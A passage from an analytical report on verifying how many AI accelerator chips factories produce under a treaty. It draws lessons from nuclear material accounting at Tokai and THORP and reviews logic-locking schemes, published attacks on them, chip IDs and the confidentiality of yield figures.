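| Opening and closing stocks of 100 kg, each measured to 2% | 2.8 kg | 2.8 kg |
| Sigma-MUF | 6.2 kg | 43.3 kg |
| Detectable loss | 20 kg | 142 kg |
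| Detectable loss in significant quantities | 2.5 | 17.8 |

At 8 tonnes, the shared errors account for nearly all of sigma-MUF, so measuring each tank twice with the same instruments would hardly reduce it.

The IAEA's planning figure is less optimistic than the table. Edwin Lyman, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, reports in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* (2005) that the agency expected an uncertainty of 1 percent when a reprocessing plant closed its balance, and that its standards for 1990 and 2001 both used this figure. One percent of 8 tonnes is 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. The detectable loss would be 263 kilograms, or about 33 significant quantities.

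### The missing plutonium at Tokai

Japan opened a reprocessing plant at Tokai in 1977. In January 2003 the government disclosed that the plant had recovered 206 kilograms less plutonium than expected. Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, reported that this was enough for 25 bombs and that the plant had extracted 6,890 kilograms since 1977. The shortfall was about 3 percent of the amount extracted.

Two months later, Japan's science ministry, MEXT, explained the gap in *核燃料サイクル開発機構 東海再処理施設における計量管理の改善状況* (2003). The 206 kilograms was a cumulative shipper-receiver difference up to September 2002. This is the difference between the amount of plutonium reactor operators calculate is in their spent fuel, based on its history in the reactor, and the amount the reprocessing plant measures in its input tank. It is separate from MUF, which is calculated starting from the measured input.

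| Where the 206 kg went | Amount | How the ministry established it |
|---|---|---|
| Into liquid waste with washings from a filter, without passing through the input tank | 106 kg | Improved analysis of the waste tanks |
| Radioactive decay while the fuel was in storage | 29 kg | Calculation, because the accounts had ignored decay before 1994 |
| Stuck to discarded pieces of fuel cladding | 12 kg | A neutron detector developed with Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory |
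| Unexplained | 59 kg | Attributed to errors in measurement and calculation |

The Japan Times' *Tokai plutonium removal figures revised* (2003) reported that the ministry blamed a computational error. That explanation fits the failure to account for decay well enough, but the 106 kilograms was real plutonium that had gone into waste tanks by a route the accounts did not cover.

The remaining 59 kilograms was still more than seven significant quantities. The ministry called it reasonable because it was only about 0.9 percent of the plutonium processed, and the IAEA confirmed the revised figure. Independent errors would have largely cancelled over 25 years, so a gap of this size suggests a shared error, and the ministry listed errors in the reactor operators' computer codes among the causes.

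Lyman doubted that the ministry could know the other amounts so precisely, because plutonium in cladding and liquid waste is hard to measure. His doubt was reasonable, since the ministry put the plutonium in the liquid waste tanks at 94 kilograms, and an error of only 10 percent in that figure would exceed one significant quantity.

The explanation came 26 years after the plant opened. According to UN News' *Nuclear material in Japan incorrectly measured in past, IAEA confirms*, the IAEA and Japan agreed in 1996 to take random samples from the waste tanks, so the work took more than six years after that. The ministry admitted that it had taken too long. *Japan’s Separated Plutonium Inventory (as at 2004)*, by CNIC, a Japanese group critical of nuclear power, lists 5.9 kilograms transferred to waste, 4.3 recovered from it, 1.6 lost to decay and a MUF of 1.0. By then the accounts listed waste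 and decay separately, which would make another hidden accumulation of this kind easier to spot.

### Dust at the plutonium fuel plant

Another plant at Tokai made reactor fuel from a mixture of plutonium and uranium oxides. Workers handled the powder inside glove boxes, sealed cabinets with gloves built into the walls. After the plant opened in 1988, the operator noticed that an unusual amount of powder was sticking to the equipment. Because of this material, which engineers call holdup, the operator's books showed more plutonium than the stocktakers could find.

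Lyman describes how the operator, a state corporation called PNC, worked with Los Alamos on an instrument that could measure the powder without opening the glove boxes, with an uncertainty of about 15 percent. By 1994 the plant's material unaccounted for (MUF) had reached about 69 kilograms. If all of it was in the glove boxes, a 15 percent error would be about 10 kilograms, so the measurement could not rule out the theft of a significant quantity.

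The IAEA wanted PNC to cut open the glove boxes, remove the powder and analyse it chemically. PNC resisted, and the disagreement became public only in 1994, through the Nuclear Control Institute, an American campaign group. Nuclear Monitor's *PU no longer unaccounted for?* (1994) reported that officials then acknowledged finding 70 kilograms (154 pounds) of plutonium as dust in 17 glove boxes.

After the dust was found, inspectors still needed an accurate figure for how much there was. PNC spent $100 million shutting the plant, recovering the powder and replacing old glove boxes. In November 1996 it announced that the MUF was below 10 kilograms. The gap had taken more than eight years to build up and resolve, including two and a half years after it became public. A remainder of just under 10 kilograms would still have been more than one significant quantity.

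Scrap from decades of fuel production at Tokai caused a similar dispute. Press reports in the mid-1990s put its plutonium content at 100 to 150 kilograms. Much of the scrap was impure, and Lyman says the best available instrument measured contaminated scrap only to within 10 to 50 percent, against an international standard of 4 percent. At 10 percent, the error on 150 kilograms would be 15 kilograms, and inspectors could reliably detect a loss only if it was at least about 49 kilograms. The IAEA asked the operator to purify the scrap so that laboratory samples would represent the whole, and in 1998 the operator agreed to a five-year programme to do so.

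### The THORP leak

The accounts at THORP contained evidence of a real loss, but the staff did not believe it. A pipe feeding one of the input tanks began to crack around July 2004. Radioactive liquid leaked onto the steel-lined floor of a sealed room that people could not enter and no camera was monitoring. Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, reconstructed the sequence of events from the operator's inquiry.

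| Date | Evidence of a loss | Response |
|---|---|---|
| August 2004 | Shipper-receiver difference of 0.59%, outside the normal range of ±0.45% | Staff considered the excess small |
| 28 August 2004 | Uranium in liquid from the room's sump | The result did not reach managers |
| 26 November 2004 | Uranium in a second sump | None recorded |
| 15 January 2005 | Sudden rise in sump level and room temperature | None recorded |
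| 24 February 2005 | More uranium in the second sump | None recorded |
| 17 March 2005 | Shipper-receiver difference of 3% | Staff suspected a calculation error, and the plant kept running |
| 13 and 14 April 2005 | Differences of 3.9% and 9% | Managers requested a camera inspection |
| 20 April 2005 | Camera showed the liquid on the floor | The plant had shut down the day before |

About 83 cubic metres of liquid had escaped. The operator calculated that it held 19 tonnes of uranium, and Lyman estimates that it held 190 kilograms of plutonium. Nuclear Engineering International's *Culture clubbed*, an account of the British safety regulator's investigation, gives 22 tonnes of fuel containing around 160 kilograms of plutonium. By either estimate, the leak contained at least twenty significant quantities of plutonium. The two plutonium estimates for this single pool of liquid differ by about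 30 kilograms.

The operator recovered the liquid by the middle of 2005, within a year of the first crack. A court fined the company £500,000 in October 2006, and the regulator allowed the plant to restart in January 2007. The US Department of Energy bulletin *Significant Radioactive Leak at Sellafield due to Operational Complacency* (2005) put the expected cleanup cost above $500 million.

Staff had an explanation for every warning sign. They thought a leak on this scale was impossible because THORP was a modern plant with welded pipes. The level gauge in the sump gave more than 100 spurious alarms between July 2004 and March 2005, and operators investigated only two. The gauge was faulty and showed a normal level while the floor was flooded.

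The accounts were also slow. Livens and Bodel explain in *Towards a simpler and safer nuclear sector* that the figures depend on laboratory samples and complex calculations, and can take more than a month after a batch of fuel has gone through. The accounts were designed to meet non-proliferation commitments, not to monitor the plant. Even so, they showed a 3 percent discrepancy, more than six times the normal limit, and another 34 days passed before anyone saw the liquid.

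The IAEA and its European counterpart Euratom had a continuous presence at THORP, with their own instruments and samples. Lyman found no sign that Euratom noticed the leak before the operator did. He concluded that officials from Euratom and the operator had been bluffing in 2001 when they described the plant's near-real-time accounting, which draws up balances far more often than once a year, as fully operational.

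The position of the leak suggests an explanation less critical of the plant's accounting. The liquid escaped just before it reached the input tank, so the operator never recorded it as having entered the later stages of the plant. Even an effective frequent balance that started at that tank would have closed normally. The loss could be found only by comparison with the reactor operators' figures, and that comparison revealed it. Mike Weightman, the chief nuclear inspector at the time of the prosecution, says in *Nuclear Safety* (Weightman, 2013), a lecture summary, that a routine review of the material balance revealed the imbalance that led to the leak's discovery.

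### Frequent balances and Page's test

Marvin Miller, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued in 1990 that weekly balances would greatly improve detection of a sudden theft. The plant that separates 8 tonnes a year handles about 160 kilograms a week. One percent of that is 1.6 kilograms, and 3.29 times 1.6 kilograms is 5.3 kilograms, less than a significant quantity.

According to Lyman, operators would need about a week to stop a large plant, clean it out and measure everything. Near-real-time accounting therefore relies on instruments that estimate the stock while the plant is running, and errors in those estimates enter every balance. If the plant holds 100 kilograms and the instruments measure it to 1 percent, sigma-MUF for the week is about 2 kilograms and the detectable loss is about 7 kilograms. If it holds 500 kilograms, the detectable loss is 24 kilograms,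 or three significant quantities.

A thief could also take a little each week. Inspectors can look for this with a sequential test, which adds up weak evidence from many balances. The British statistician E. S. Page published the best-known version in 1954 for use in factory quality control. In its simplest form, the inspector keeps a running score:

S(i) = max(0, S(i−1) + x(i) − k)

Here x(i) is the loss shown by balance i, divided by its sigma, and k is an allowance for ordinary variation. The score rises when balances repeatedly show losses larger than the allowance and falls when they do not. It never goes below zero, so a long run of good weeks cannot hide a later theft. An alarm sounds when the score passes a limit h. Because each week's closing stock is the next week's opening stock, overestimating it makes the loss look smaller in one balance and larger in the next. Statisticians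 correct for this link before they apply the test.

The table uses a sigma of 2 kilograms, an allowance of half a sigma and a limit of four sigma. The waiting times come from a standard approximation.

| Steady weekly loss | Average wait for an alarm | Plutonium gone by then |
|---|---|---|
| None | 340 weeks (a false alarm) | None |
| 0.2 kg | 180 weeks | 36 kg |
| 1 kg | 27 weeks | 27 kg |
| 2 kg | 8 weeks | 17 kg |
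| 4 kg | 3 weeks | 13 kg |

Page's test catches a steady loss of 2 kilograms a week much sooner than an annual balance would. It does little to detect a loss of 0.2 kilograms a week, and an alarm after 180 weeks would be hard to tell from a false alarm.

The test also assumes that errors are independent from week to week. Balancing the accounts more often does not remove an error that repeats every week. If the input tank reads 1 percent high, the accounts will show a false loss of 1.6 kilograms every week, and an alarm will sound after about twelve weeks. If it reads 1 percent low, someone could remove 1.6 kilograms every week, or about 80 kilograms in a year, without the accounts showing a loss.

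The IAEA tries to limit those errors by publishing target values for the accuracy of common measurements, with separate targets for independent and shared errors. National regulators check the resulting alarm levels. In February 2026 an inspector from Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) visited Springfields, a plant that makes uranium fuel. According to *Springfields Works inspection ID 54195* (ONR, 2026), the inspector sought evidence that the operator could trace its balances to source data and justify its alarm levels statistically. An alarm level can be statistically sound and still exceed a significant quantity, because it depends on how well the plant can measure.

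Seals and cameras let inspectors rely on an old measurement without repeating it. A seal shows whether anyone has opened a container since the last inspection, and a camera shows whether anyone has moved it. When MEXT reported the IAEA's view that there was no risk of diversion at Tokai, it cited seals, cameras, inspections and checks on the plant's design. CNIC describes surveillance and seals as additions to the accounts, which it says remain the core of the system.

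### The dispute over large plants

In a paper for the Nuclear Control Institute, Miller examined whether IAEA inspections worked at plants that handle plutonium in bulk. His main example was Rokkasho, a Japanese reprocessing plant designed for 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year. He calculated that with an uncertainty of 1 percent and one full stocktake a year, the IAEA could reliably detect only losses of at least 246 kilograms of plutonium. That is over 30 significant quantities, and the agency's goal was to detect one.

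The IAEA had effectively acknowledged the limits of material accounting by setting itself a looser standard, the accountancy verification goal, based on what measurements at a given plant could detect. It dropped this standard from its revised criteria in 1991. Lyman notes that some people saw the change as a return to stricter standards, but he thought it could equally have hidden how little the accounts could detect.

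Miller and the IAEA disagreed more about what the goal was for. Miller thought it reasonable to treat the detection goals as performance criteria, so that inspectors could not safeguard a plant where they could not meet the goals. The IAEA uses the goals to plan inspections and draws its conclusions from all its evidence. While the 206-kilogram gap at Tokai was still officially open, the agency's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, said he remained confident that nobody had diverted any material. UN News reports that the agency expected the corrected figures to match its own verification data. On Miller's criterion, a plant with an unexplained gap of that size would have failed.

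The authorities that investigated the three gaps found innocent causes for all of them, and other safeguards had given inspectors reason to expect this. But the two Japanese gaps lasted for years, even though Japan did not want to be suspected and had every reason to cooperate. In France, Euratom reported an unacceptable amount of material unaccounted for at a Cadarache plutonium plant in 2002 and did not accept the company's explanation until about 2004.

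The engineers who designed the system for Rokkasho supported Lyman's case when they called the open cooperation of the IAEA, the state and the operator the most important factor in their success. Lyman replied that such a system would probably fail against an uncooperative state, the case that matters most. He also objected that the agency shares a laboratory at the site with the operator, which creates opportunities for tampering.

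He suggested that inspectors accept more false alarms, as airport security does, for a better chance of catching a theft. Accepting false alarms in 20 percent of balances instead of 5 percent would only reduce the detectable loss at the 8-tonne plant from 263 to 199 kilograms. THORP also shows that people tend to ignore an instrument that often gives false alarms. More alarms would help only if inspectors had a quick, inexpensive way to check each one.

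The argument is unsettled. Nobody has shown that accounts alone can detect a loss of 8 kilograms at a plant of Rokkasho's size, and the IAEA does not rely on them alone. IAEA Bulletin (1990) warned that automation might make it harder for inspectors to reach the material they had to verify. NPEC still counts reprocessing, enrichment and fuel plants as the most demanding facilities the agency inspects. THORP, one of the few large examples, closed because demand for reprocessing fell.

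### Which lessons apply to chip factories

Sigma-MUF, the statistical uncertainty in a nuclear plant's material balance, has no direct equivalent for dies, because inspectors can count dies exactly. If they could examine every die that a factory claims to have lost, they would need little of the mathematics that nuclear inspectors use.

Chip accounting resembles nuclear accounting more closely if inspectors have to rely on a predicted yield. A fuel plant's shipper-receiver difference compares a model's prediction with what the plant reports, just as an inspector would compare a yield model's prediction with the declared yield. But the nuclear prediction is far more accurate. The normal range at THORP was ±0.45 percent, whereas the usual yield models give between 45 and 56 percent for the same large die and defect density. No yield prediction for accelerators is accurate enough to flag a 3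 percent shortfall.

THORP's figure for incoming plutonium also came from outside the plant, from the reactor records of its customers. These were power companies in Britain, continental Europe and Japan, and they had an interest in a correct account of the plutonium. A chip factory receives blank silicon, so no outsider knows how many working chips it should produce, except perhaps a customer with detailed test data from the same process.

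Page's test would suit chip yields because a factory produces new figures every day. But the test detects changes, so a treaty body would first need a baseline it could trust.

The operator at Tokai measured carefully at one point but lost track of 106 kilograms that bypassed it in filter washings. A chip factory also has material that can bypass a measurement point, such as wafers that engineers pull for experiments, scrapped wafers, and edge dies that nobody tests. An account that started at wafer test would miss all of these, so the count has to begin when a blank wafer enters the line.

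The delays may matter most. Suppose a factory starts 10,000 accelerator wafers a month and, as in the earlier example, declares a defect density of 0.11 when the true one is 0.10. It hides about 20,700 dies a month. If inspectors took 34 days to act on a clear signal, as at THORP, the factory would gain another 23,000 or so. If it stalled for two and a half years, as PNC did after the disclosure, it would gain about 620,000. Delay matters less in the nuclear cases because plutonium stuck in a glove box or lying on a floor does not help anyone build a bomb, whereas hidden accelerators could be running throughout the dispute.

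Each gap in the nuclear accounts closed, to the extent that it did, when somebody found and measured the material. PNC had to dismantle a production line to do this. A chip inspector could do it much more cheaply by counting and retesting the rejects, provided that they still existed. Over 10,000 wafers, the factory in the example would declare about 351,000 rejects. If the hidden dies were still among them, 5.9 percent would be good, and retesting 50 at random would give a 95 percent chance of finding at least one, though a single good die would not prove cheating.

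At about a gram and a half each, 351,000 dies weigh roughly half a tonne, so a factory could keep its rejects as evidence in a locked storeroom under the kind of seals and cameras the IAEA already uses. The dispute over Tokai's scrap shows why a treaty should require such storage before production starts. Once an operator has mixed, ground or dissolved its waste, inspectors have to negotiate for years to recover it in a measurable form, and a factory that had crushed its rejects could not restore them.

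## Engineering designs against factories that understate their yield

Sealing rejected dies in a storeroom protects only the ones that reach it, and a count could expose a shortfall but would not recover the missing dies. Chip designers also worry that the factories they hire will divert dies, and since the early 2000s engineers have proposed circuits that would make diverted dies useless.

### Surplus chips as a commercial problem

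Most chip designers own no factory, so they send a contract factory, or foundry, the chip's layout, the test patterns and the correct responses. The foundry makes the wafers, tests the dies and tells the designer how many work. Tehranipoor (2018), in the University of Florida lecture slides *Hardware Metering*, notes that extra chips are simple and cheap to make once the masks exist, and that designers have too little contact with the foundry to keep count. *Benchmarking at the Frontier of Hardware Security* (2020) describes the usual threat, in which a malicious foundry builds more chips than the customer ordered and sells the surplus on grey markets.

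A foundry can use a false yield figure to hide extra chips. If the factory in the earlier example were a foundry that overstated its defect density by 0.01, it would have about 20,700 chips left over after filling the customer's order.

Nobody knows how often this happens. In *A critical view on the real-world security of logic locking*, Engels, Hoffmann and Paar (2022) accept that the largest foundries probably would not risk their reputations and contracts, but note that many smaller ones take on low-volume work. They add that researchers have little insight into what companies want or do about the problem. Reputation would restrain foundries less under a treaty, because a government that wanted undeclared chips could reward a foundry for cheating.

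### Why the first chip locks failed

The best-known early defence is EPIC, which Roy, Koushanfar and Markov published in 2008. It adds logic gates called XOR gates to the chip's wiring. An XOR gate passes a signal unchanged if its second input is 0 and flips it if that input is 1. The designer puts some of these gates in place of plain wires and others in place of inverters, which always flip the signal. The chip works only if each XOR gate receives the right bit, and together those bits form the key. The foundry can see all the gates in the layout but does not know which bit each one needs.

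EPIC also aims to let the designer count chips. When a die first powers up, it generates its own pair of encryption keys and burns them into fuses. The foundry sends the public key to the designer, who returns the unlocking key in a form that only that die can decrypt. The foundry cannot unlock a die without asking the designer, so the designer knows how many dies the foundry has unlocked.

However, the foundry has to unlock a die before it can test whether the die works. In the running example, it would ask for 600,000 keys, one for every die it started, and report whatever yield it liked. The 20,700 hidden dies would all have valid keys from the designer. *CSST* (Rahman, Forte and colleagues, 2014) identifies this as the flaw in the existing locks, since nothing stops a foundry from understating its yield and asking for more keys. Tehranipoor finds the same weakness in two other families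 of locks, because a die's request for a key contains no information about whether the die works.

### The Connecticut Secure Split-Test

In 2013 Contreras, Rahman and Tehranipoor proposed a scheme in which the foundry tests dies while they are still locked, and only the design owner can interpret the results. It was slow because the foundry had to send the owner a number from each die and wait for a reply before testing that die. The Connecticut Secure Split-Test (CSST), which Rahman and colleagues designed to replace it, exchanges the data in batches.

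1. Each die generates a random number from electrical noise and stores it in memory that accepts data only once. Two parts of the number lock the die's logic, and a third scrambles its test output. The die encrypts the number with the owner's public key and outputs only the encrypted version.
2. The foundry runs the test patterns on every die. It sends the owner each die's identity number, its encrypted random number and a signature, which is a short summary of the scrambled output.
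3. The owner decrypts the random number, calculates the signature that a faultless die with that number would give, and compares the two. A die passes if they match.
4. The foundry marks the passing dies and sends the wafers to an assembly plant for packaging.
5. The owner sends the assembly plant a new random number, which changes the scrambling. The plant therefore cannot skip its own test and return the signatures from the first one.
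6. The plant tests the packages and returns the new signatures in one batch.
7. The owner decides which packages pass, and sends back a list of them with a different unlocking key for each.
8. The plant writes each key into the matching chip. Chips without a key continue to give wrong answers.

Anyone who knows the die's random number can easily calculate the unlocking key. Two parts of that number, T1 and T2, are used for locking, and the key is T1 ⊕ T2, where ⊕ compares two strings of bits and writes a 1 wherever they differ. If T1 is 1011 and T2 is 0110, the key is 1101. Each locking gate receives the circuit's signal, a bit of T1, and a bit of T2 ⊕ key. With the correct key, T2 ⊕ key equals T1 (here, 0110 ⊕ 1101 = 1011), so the two added bits cancel and the signal passes unchanged. Before the key arrives, the gates flip the signal wherever T1 and T2 differ, which is three of the four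 places in this example.

A foundry could hide good dies from such an owner by sending wrong signatures for some of them. The owner cannot tell a false signature from a faulty die, so it would reject them. But rejected dies get no key, so the 20,700 dies the foundry kept would not compute. The scheme does not reveal the true yield, but it removes the reward for understating it. Whoever counted the keys would know how many chips could work. The lock would also disable rejects that a less demanding user might have used.

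Accelerators would complicate the test because the owner gives one verdict for the whole die, so a die with a single faulty core would fail. In the earlier model of a die with spare cores, this would discard about 166,000 sellable dies per 10,000 wafers. To avoid this, the owner would need a separate signature for each core.

### Overheads and simulated security

Rahman and colleagues estimated how much area the added circuits would take in a design of ten million gates. The scrambler takes up most of that area. During a test, a chip links its storage cells into long chains so that a tester can shift data in and out, and the scrambler shuffles the outputs of those chains. The estimates assume 1,000 chains.

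| Design | Extra area with 1,024 locking gates | With 10,240 locking gates |
|---|---|---|
| Original 2013 scheme | 0.022% | 0.032% |
| CSST, each output can go to 10 places | 0.037% | 0.047% |
| CSST, each output can go to 100 places | 0.137% | 0.158% |
| CSST, each output can go to all 1,000 places | 1.136% | 1.576% |
| CSST, outputs compressed 50 to 1 before scrambling | 0.024% | 0.034% |

Even the largest figure would be tolerable. If the added circuits made an 8 square centimetre die 1.6 percent bigger, its Poisson yield would fall from 44.9 to 44.4 percent, a loss of about 3,400 good dies per 10,000 wafers. But an accelerator has tens of billions of transistors, and the percentages may not apply at that scale. The estimates also assume 1,024-bit encryption keys, which are shorter than now recommended.

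The table leaves out the computing the owner would have to do. The lock alters each die's logic differently, so the owner apparently has to simulate the whole circuit separately for every die to learn what it should output. For the example factory, the owner would need to run 600,000 accelerator simulations for the wafer test alone. Rahman and colleagues do not report how long a simulation takes.

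To test the scrambling, they simulated 40 dies of each of two standard benchmark circuits and measured the share of output bits that differed from the true response. The ideal is 50 percent, because the foundry then learns nothing from the output. When half of the chains had extra scrambling gates, the new scheme reached 50.0 percent on one circuit and 49.3 percent on the other, compared with about 36 percent on both for the 2013 scheme. The same die's outputs at the foundry and at the assembly plant differed by 28 to 48 percent, depending on the circuit and the size of the scrambler.

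These results show that the scrambled output looks random, but they are little evidence that the design would withstand a foundry that opens the chip or alters the masks. Rahman and colleagues argue that seven kinds of attack would fail, but they do not try any of them. For instance, they expect that rerouting the random-number circuit would be prohibitively expensive. They also say that a foundry that kept submitting guesses would damage its reputation by appearing to have a low yield, but this would not deter a factory that wanted to report a low yield anyway.

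This evidence includes no manufactured chip and is much too weak to support the conclusion that the scheme prevents piracy completely. The 2013 version had already proved vulnerable to a foundry that pushed a known pattern, such as all zeros, straight through the test chains.

### Attacks on logic locking

Locking schemes have a poor record. In 2015, separate groups led by El Massad and Subramanyan showed how a foundry could find the key if it had the locked layout and one working chip from the market. Their software looks for an input on which the remaining candidate keys produce different outputs, runs that input on the working chip, and discards every key whose output doesn't match the chip's. A fairly small number of inputs was enough, even for keys of up to 128 bits. According to Engels and colleagues, Subramanyan's attack broke effectively every scheme then available that inserted its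 gates at random.

El Massad, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Logic Locking for Secure Outsourced Chip Fabrication*, then presented an attack that doesn't need a working chip. Designers use software to turn a description of what a chip should do into a compact circuit, and lock the circuit afterwards. The attacker guesses a key, works out what the chip would do with it, and has the same software build a circuit for that function. If the result looks very different from the locked circuit, the guess is wrong. The attack recovered a significant fraction of the key bits on eight benchmark circuits.

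Designers responded with stronger locks, which researchers then attacked. Engels and colleagues describe a supposedly provably secure scheme that another team unlocked within minutes. Dasgupta, Paria and Bhunia (2026) report in *CIPHR* that locks built to resist the 2015 attacks remained vulnerable to attacks that analyse the circuit's structure or use machine learning. They propose replacing sensitive parts of the chip with programmable blocks that the owner configures after manufacture, and assume that existing methods will protect the configuration data from physical probing.

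Most of these attacks recover a key shared by every chip of a design, so they count less against the Connecticut scheme. Engels and colleagues criticise attack papers for declaring success at that point, because a foundry still could not activate surplus dies if each needed its own key. Under the Connecticut scheme, a foundry would have to work out each die's random number. It could probably do so if it saw the die's true output, so the scheme depends on scrambling that output. *ScanSAT* (2019) describes an attack on scrambled test output in general.

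Foundries also have physical access to the chips, which the literature long neglected. A locked chip needs its internal key whenever it is running, so the key is present in the circuit as a constant signal. Engels and colleagues argue that a foundry could read it with the probes it already uses to diagnose faulty chips. If each die had its own key, the foundry would have to repeat this for every hidden die, which would be slow for 20,700 of them.

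Altering the masks would be more efficient. Foundries routinely repair defects in masks far more cheaply than they could make new ones, and Engels and colleagues show that the same tools could permanently ground a gate's input. They also note that every scheme with individual keys relies on a source of randomness inside the chip. If a foundry altered that source in the Connecticut scheme so that it could predict the numbers, it could calculate every key, submit false signatures for some good dies and unlock them later. An owner who compared the decrypted numbers would notice if most of the bits never changed. The tampering would be harder to detect if the numbers looked random but followed a pattern known to the foundry, though this would take more than a few rewired gates. Engels and colleagues analysed their attacks only in theory. They concluded that locking "needs a fundamental rethinking"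 before it can stop overproduction.

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a more recent design, specifically for AI chips, that fills an accelerator with many small security blocks. Each block checks a signed licence before the chip may run, and random numbers in each exchange prevent anyone from reusing an old licence. Tampering should be harder because an attacker would have to disable every block. A licence that covered only a limited amount of computing might also avoid EPIC's flaw, because the factory could test a die without gaining permanent use of it. According to the paper, manufacturers could build the blocks from standard components, but the system remains a design.

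### Electronic chip IDs

Locks would require new chip designs, but many chips already carry an electronic ID. According to Cankaya's blog post *TSMC most definitely has a golden record of all AI chips*, this ID typically encodes the lot, the wafer and the die's position on the wafer. The factory burns it into one-time fuses during wafer test, and an inspector can read it through test pins on the circuit board without opening the package. A forger could corrupt the number by blowing more fuses, but could not change it to a chosen value without rebuilding the circuit on bare silicon.

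The information above comes from an industry standard published in 2013. Cankaya infers the rest, citing no statement by TSMC. The post's title is confident, but in the text Cankaya writes that TSMC has such a record "in all likelihood", and that it would be surprising if the company used neither the standard ID nor one of its own. The inference is reasonable, because factories need to trace faults back to particular wafers and machines. It is less clear how long TSMC keeps the records, or whether they include rejected dies, which matter most for checking yield.

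With a complete record, a single chip could expose a false reject. If inspectors found an accelerator running in an undeclared data centre, and its ID matched a die that the factory had listed as a failure, the factory would have to explain why that die worked. A careful factory would therefore give its hidden dies blank IDs or copies of declared ones, which is easy because it writes the IDs itself. Tehranipoor warns that a foundry can put the same ID on several chips, and that anyone checking a few among millions is unlikely to find a matching pair.

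Copies would be easier to catch if declared chips were on a register. The obligations that Baker considers would require states to report the identifier and location of each advanced AI chip. Inspectors who found a hidden chip could then check its ID against the register, and a declared chip with the same ID would be evidence of cheating. Some circuits derive an ID from tiny random variations in the silicon, which a foundry cannot copy. Even then, as Tehranipoor notes, the designer learns of a surplus chip only by obtaining it and finding that its ID is not in the database.

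Cankaya mainly worries that someone might alter the records later. In 2025, Taiwanese authorities detained three people, including current and former TSMC employees, over the alleged theft of process secrets, and an insider with similar access might delete the entries for smuggled chips. Cankaya wants TSMC to publish a cryptographic commitment to its list of IDs, which is a short code calculated from the whole list. If anyone changed an entry, the list would no longer match the code. The list itself would stay private.

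A commitment prevents a record from being changed later, but the record may already be false. Cankaya addresses this in a footnote and considers the worry contrived, because someone would have had to make secret chips before governments wanted them and then pressure TSMC into hiding them without any outsider or whistleblower noticing. That is a good argument about chips TSMC has already made, but it does not apply to chips made after a treaty takes effect, when a state has a reason to falsify the record from the first entry.

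### Who could hold the keys

The Connecticut scheme and its successors assume an honest design owner. Dasgupta and colleagues describe their approach as a zero-trust model, yet they list the owner as trustworthy. The assumption suits a company that loses sales to pirated copies. Nvidia and TSMC are separate companies in different countries, and if Nvidia held the keys to the chips TSMC makes for it, TSMC could not easily hide chips from Nvidia. But a cap on production would give Nvidia a reason to want undeclared chips too.

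A lock that needs the designer's keys fits Huawei and SMIC much worse. If their government wanted hidden accelerators, Huawei could supply the extra keys or leave the lock out of the design. *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2025), from the American standards agency NIST, treats cooperation between dishonest parties in the supply chain as a problem that needs its own analysis, and under a treaty such cooperation would be the main case to guard against.

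A treaty body could hold the keys instead. To do the owner's job in the Connecticut scheme, it would need the complete design and the test patterns, which designers would be very reluctant to hand over. Alternatively, the designer could still judge the test results, but each die would have a second lock to which only the treaty body had keys. The treaty body would issue one key for each chip the designer declared, up to the treaty limit, without seeing the design. If the second lock was secure, the designer and factory could not unlock a hidden die even by working together. Nobody appears to have built or simulated such an arrangement.

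It would also let the treaty body cut off a country's chip supply by withholding keys. Splitting each key between rival states would prevent any one of them from unlocking chips secretly, but would let each block the others. Governments that regard accelerators as vital to their security might refuse both arrangements.

Another approach splits manufacturing between two factories. The first makes the transistors and the lower layers of wiring, and the second adds the upper layers. The first factory cannot finish or fully test a die, so it would have no die yield to understate, and the second could count the wafers as they arrived. But researchers have shown that they can often infer the missing connections from the layout of the lower layers. A state that did this would need only its own line for the upper wiring to finish undeclared wafers. Each state would also have to let a factory abroad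 complete its most advanced chips.

Whoever held the keys, inspectors would still have to confirm that the chips contained the lock. Wasil and colleagues suggest taking samples, possibly midway through production, to check that chips have the agreed mechanisms. This would be difficult, because engineers would have to strip a sampled die layer by layer and compare billions of transistors with an approved layout, and a designer working with the factory could have hidden a bypass in the layout itself. A state might also keep making an older design that has no lock. This is one reason for the inspections in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, which would confirm that a factory makes only authorised designs.

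In the most recent assessment, Ilhan and colleagues surveyed attacks and countermeasures from design through manufacturing and concluded that no single technique gives enough protection. They recommend combining several, with the strictest checks on the chips where a successful attack would do the most harm, and they see a role for neutral third parties as verifiers. The lead author works at ASML, the Dutch maker of lithography machines, according to Oxford AIGI's staff profile *Aytunç Ilhan*. Applied to counting chips, their advice would make locks one check among several, alongside stored rejects and registered IDs.

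## Checking yield figures without disclosing them

Stored rejects and registered IDs could show inspectors how many working chips a factory made, but both would also reveal its yield, which manufacturers guard as a trade secret. Honest companies would resist a treaty that required them to disclose it, and a company with hidden chips could raise the same objection. The United States government has twice met this resistance to requests far less intrusive than an inspection.

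### What a yield figure gives away

Suppose a factory spends an illustrative $15,000 on each accelerator wafer, and each wafer carries 60 dies. A good die then costs about $557 at a yield of 44.9 percent and $417 at 60 percent. A customer who knew the yield and roughly knew the wafer cost could estimate the factory's profit on each chip and bargain over it.

Customers often know the yield of their own chips from test results, but they do not normally know the yield of other customers' chips on the same process. A customer that learned a rival's similar die had a yield ten percentage points higher could ask for a discount or press the factory's engineers for more attention. A competing foundry would learn from yield figures how mature the process was and whether it was ready for large dies. Another government would learn how many accelerators a country could make from its wafers, so yield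 can be sensitive for security as well as commercial reasons. Outsiders have only rumours and estimates of the yields of SMIC's most advanced processes.

Other figures can also reveal a factory's yield. NIST's *NOFO2 Financial Model Template Instructions*, written for applicants to an American chip subsidy programme, calculate a factory's revenue by multiplying capacity, utilisation, yield and average selling price. Anyone who knows the revenue and the other three numbers can therefore work out the yield. If a factory can start 120,000 wafers a year with 60 dies each, runs at 75 percent of capacity and earns $1.2 billion by selling dies at $500, it must have sold 2.4 million of the 5.4 million dies it started, a yield of about 44 percent. The calculation is harder for a company that sells many products at different prices.

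### How manufacturers answered Washington

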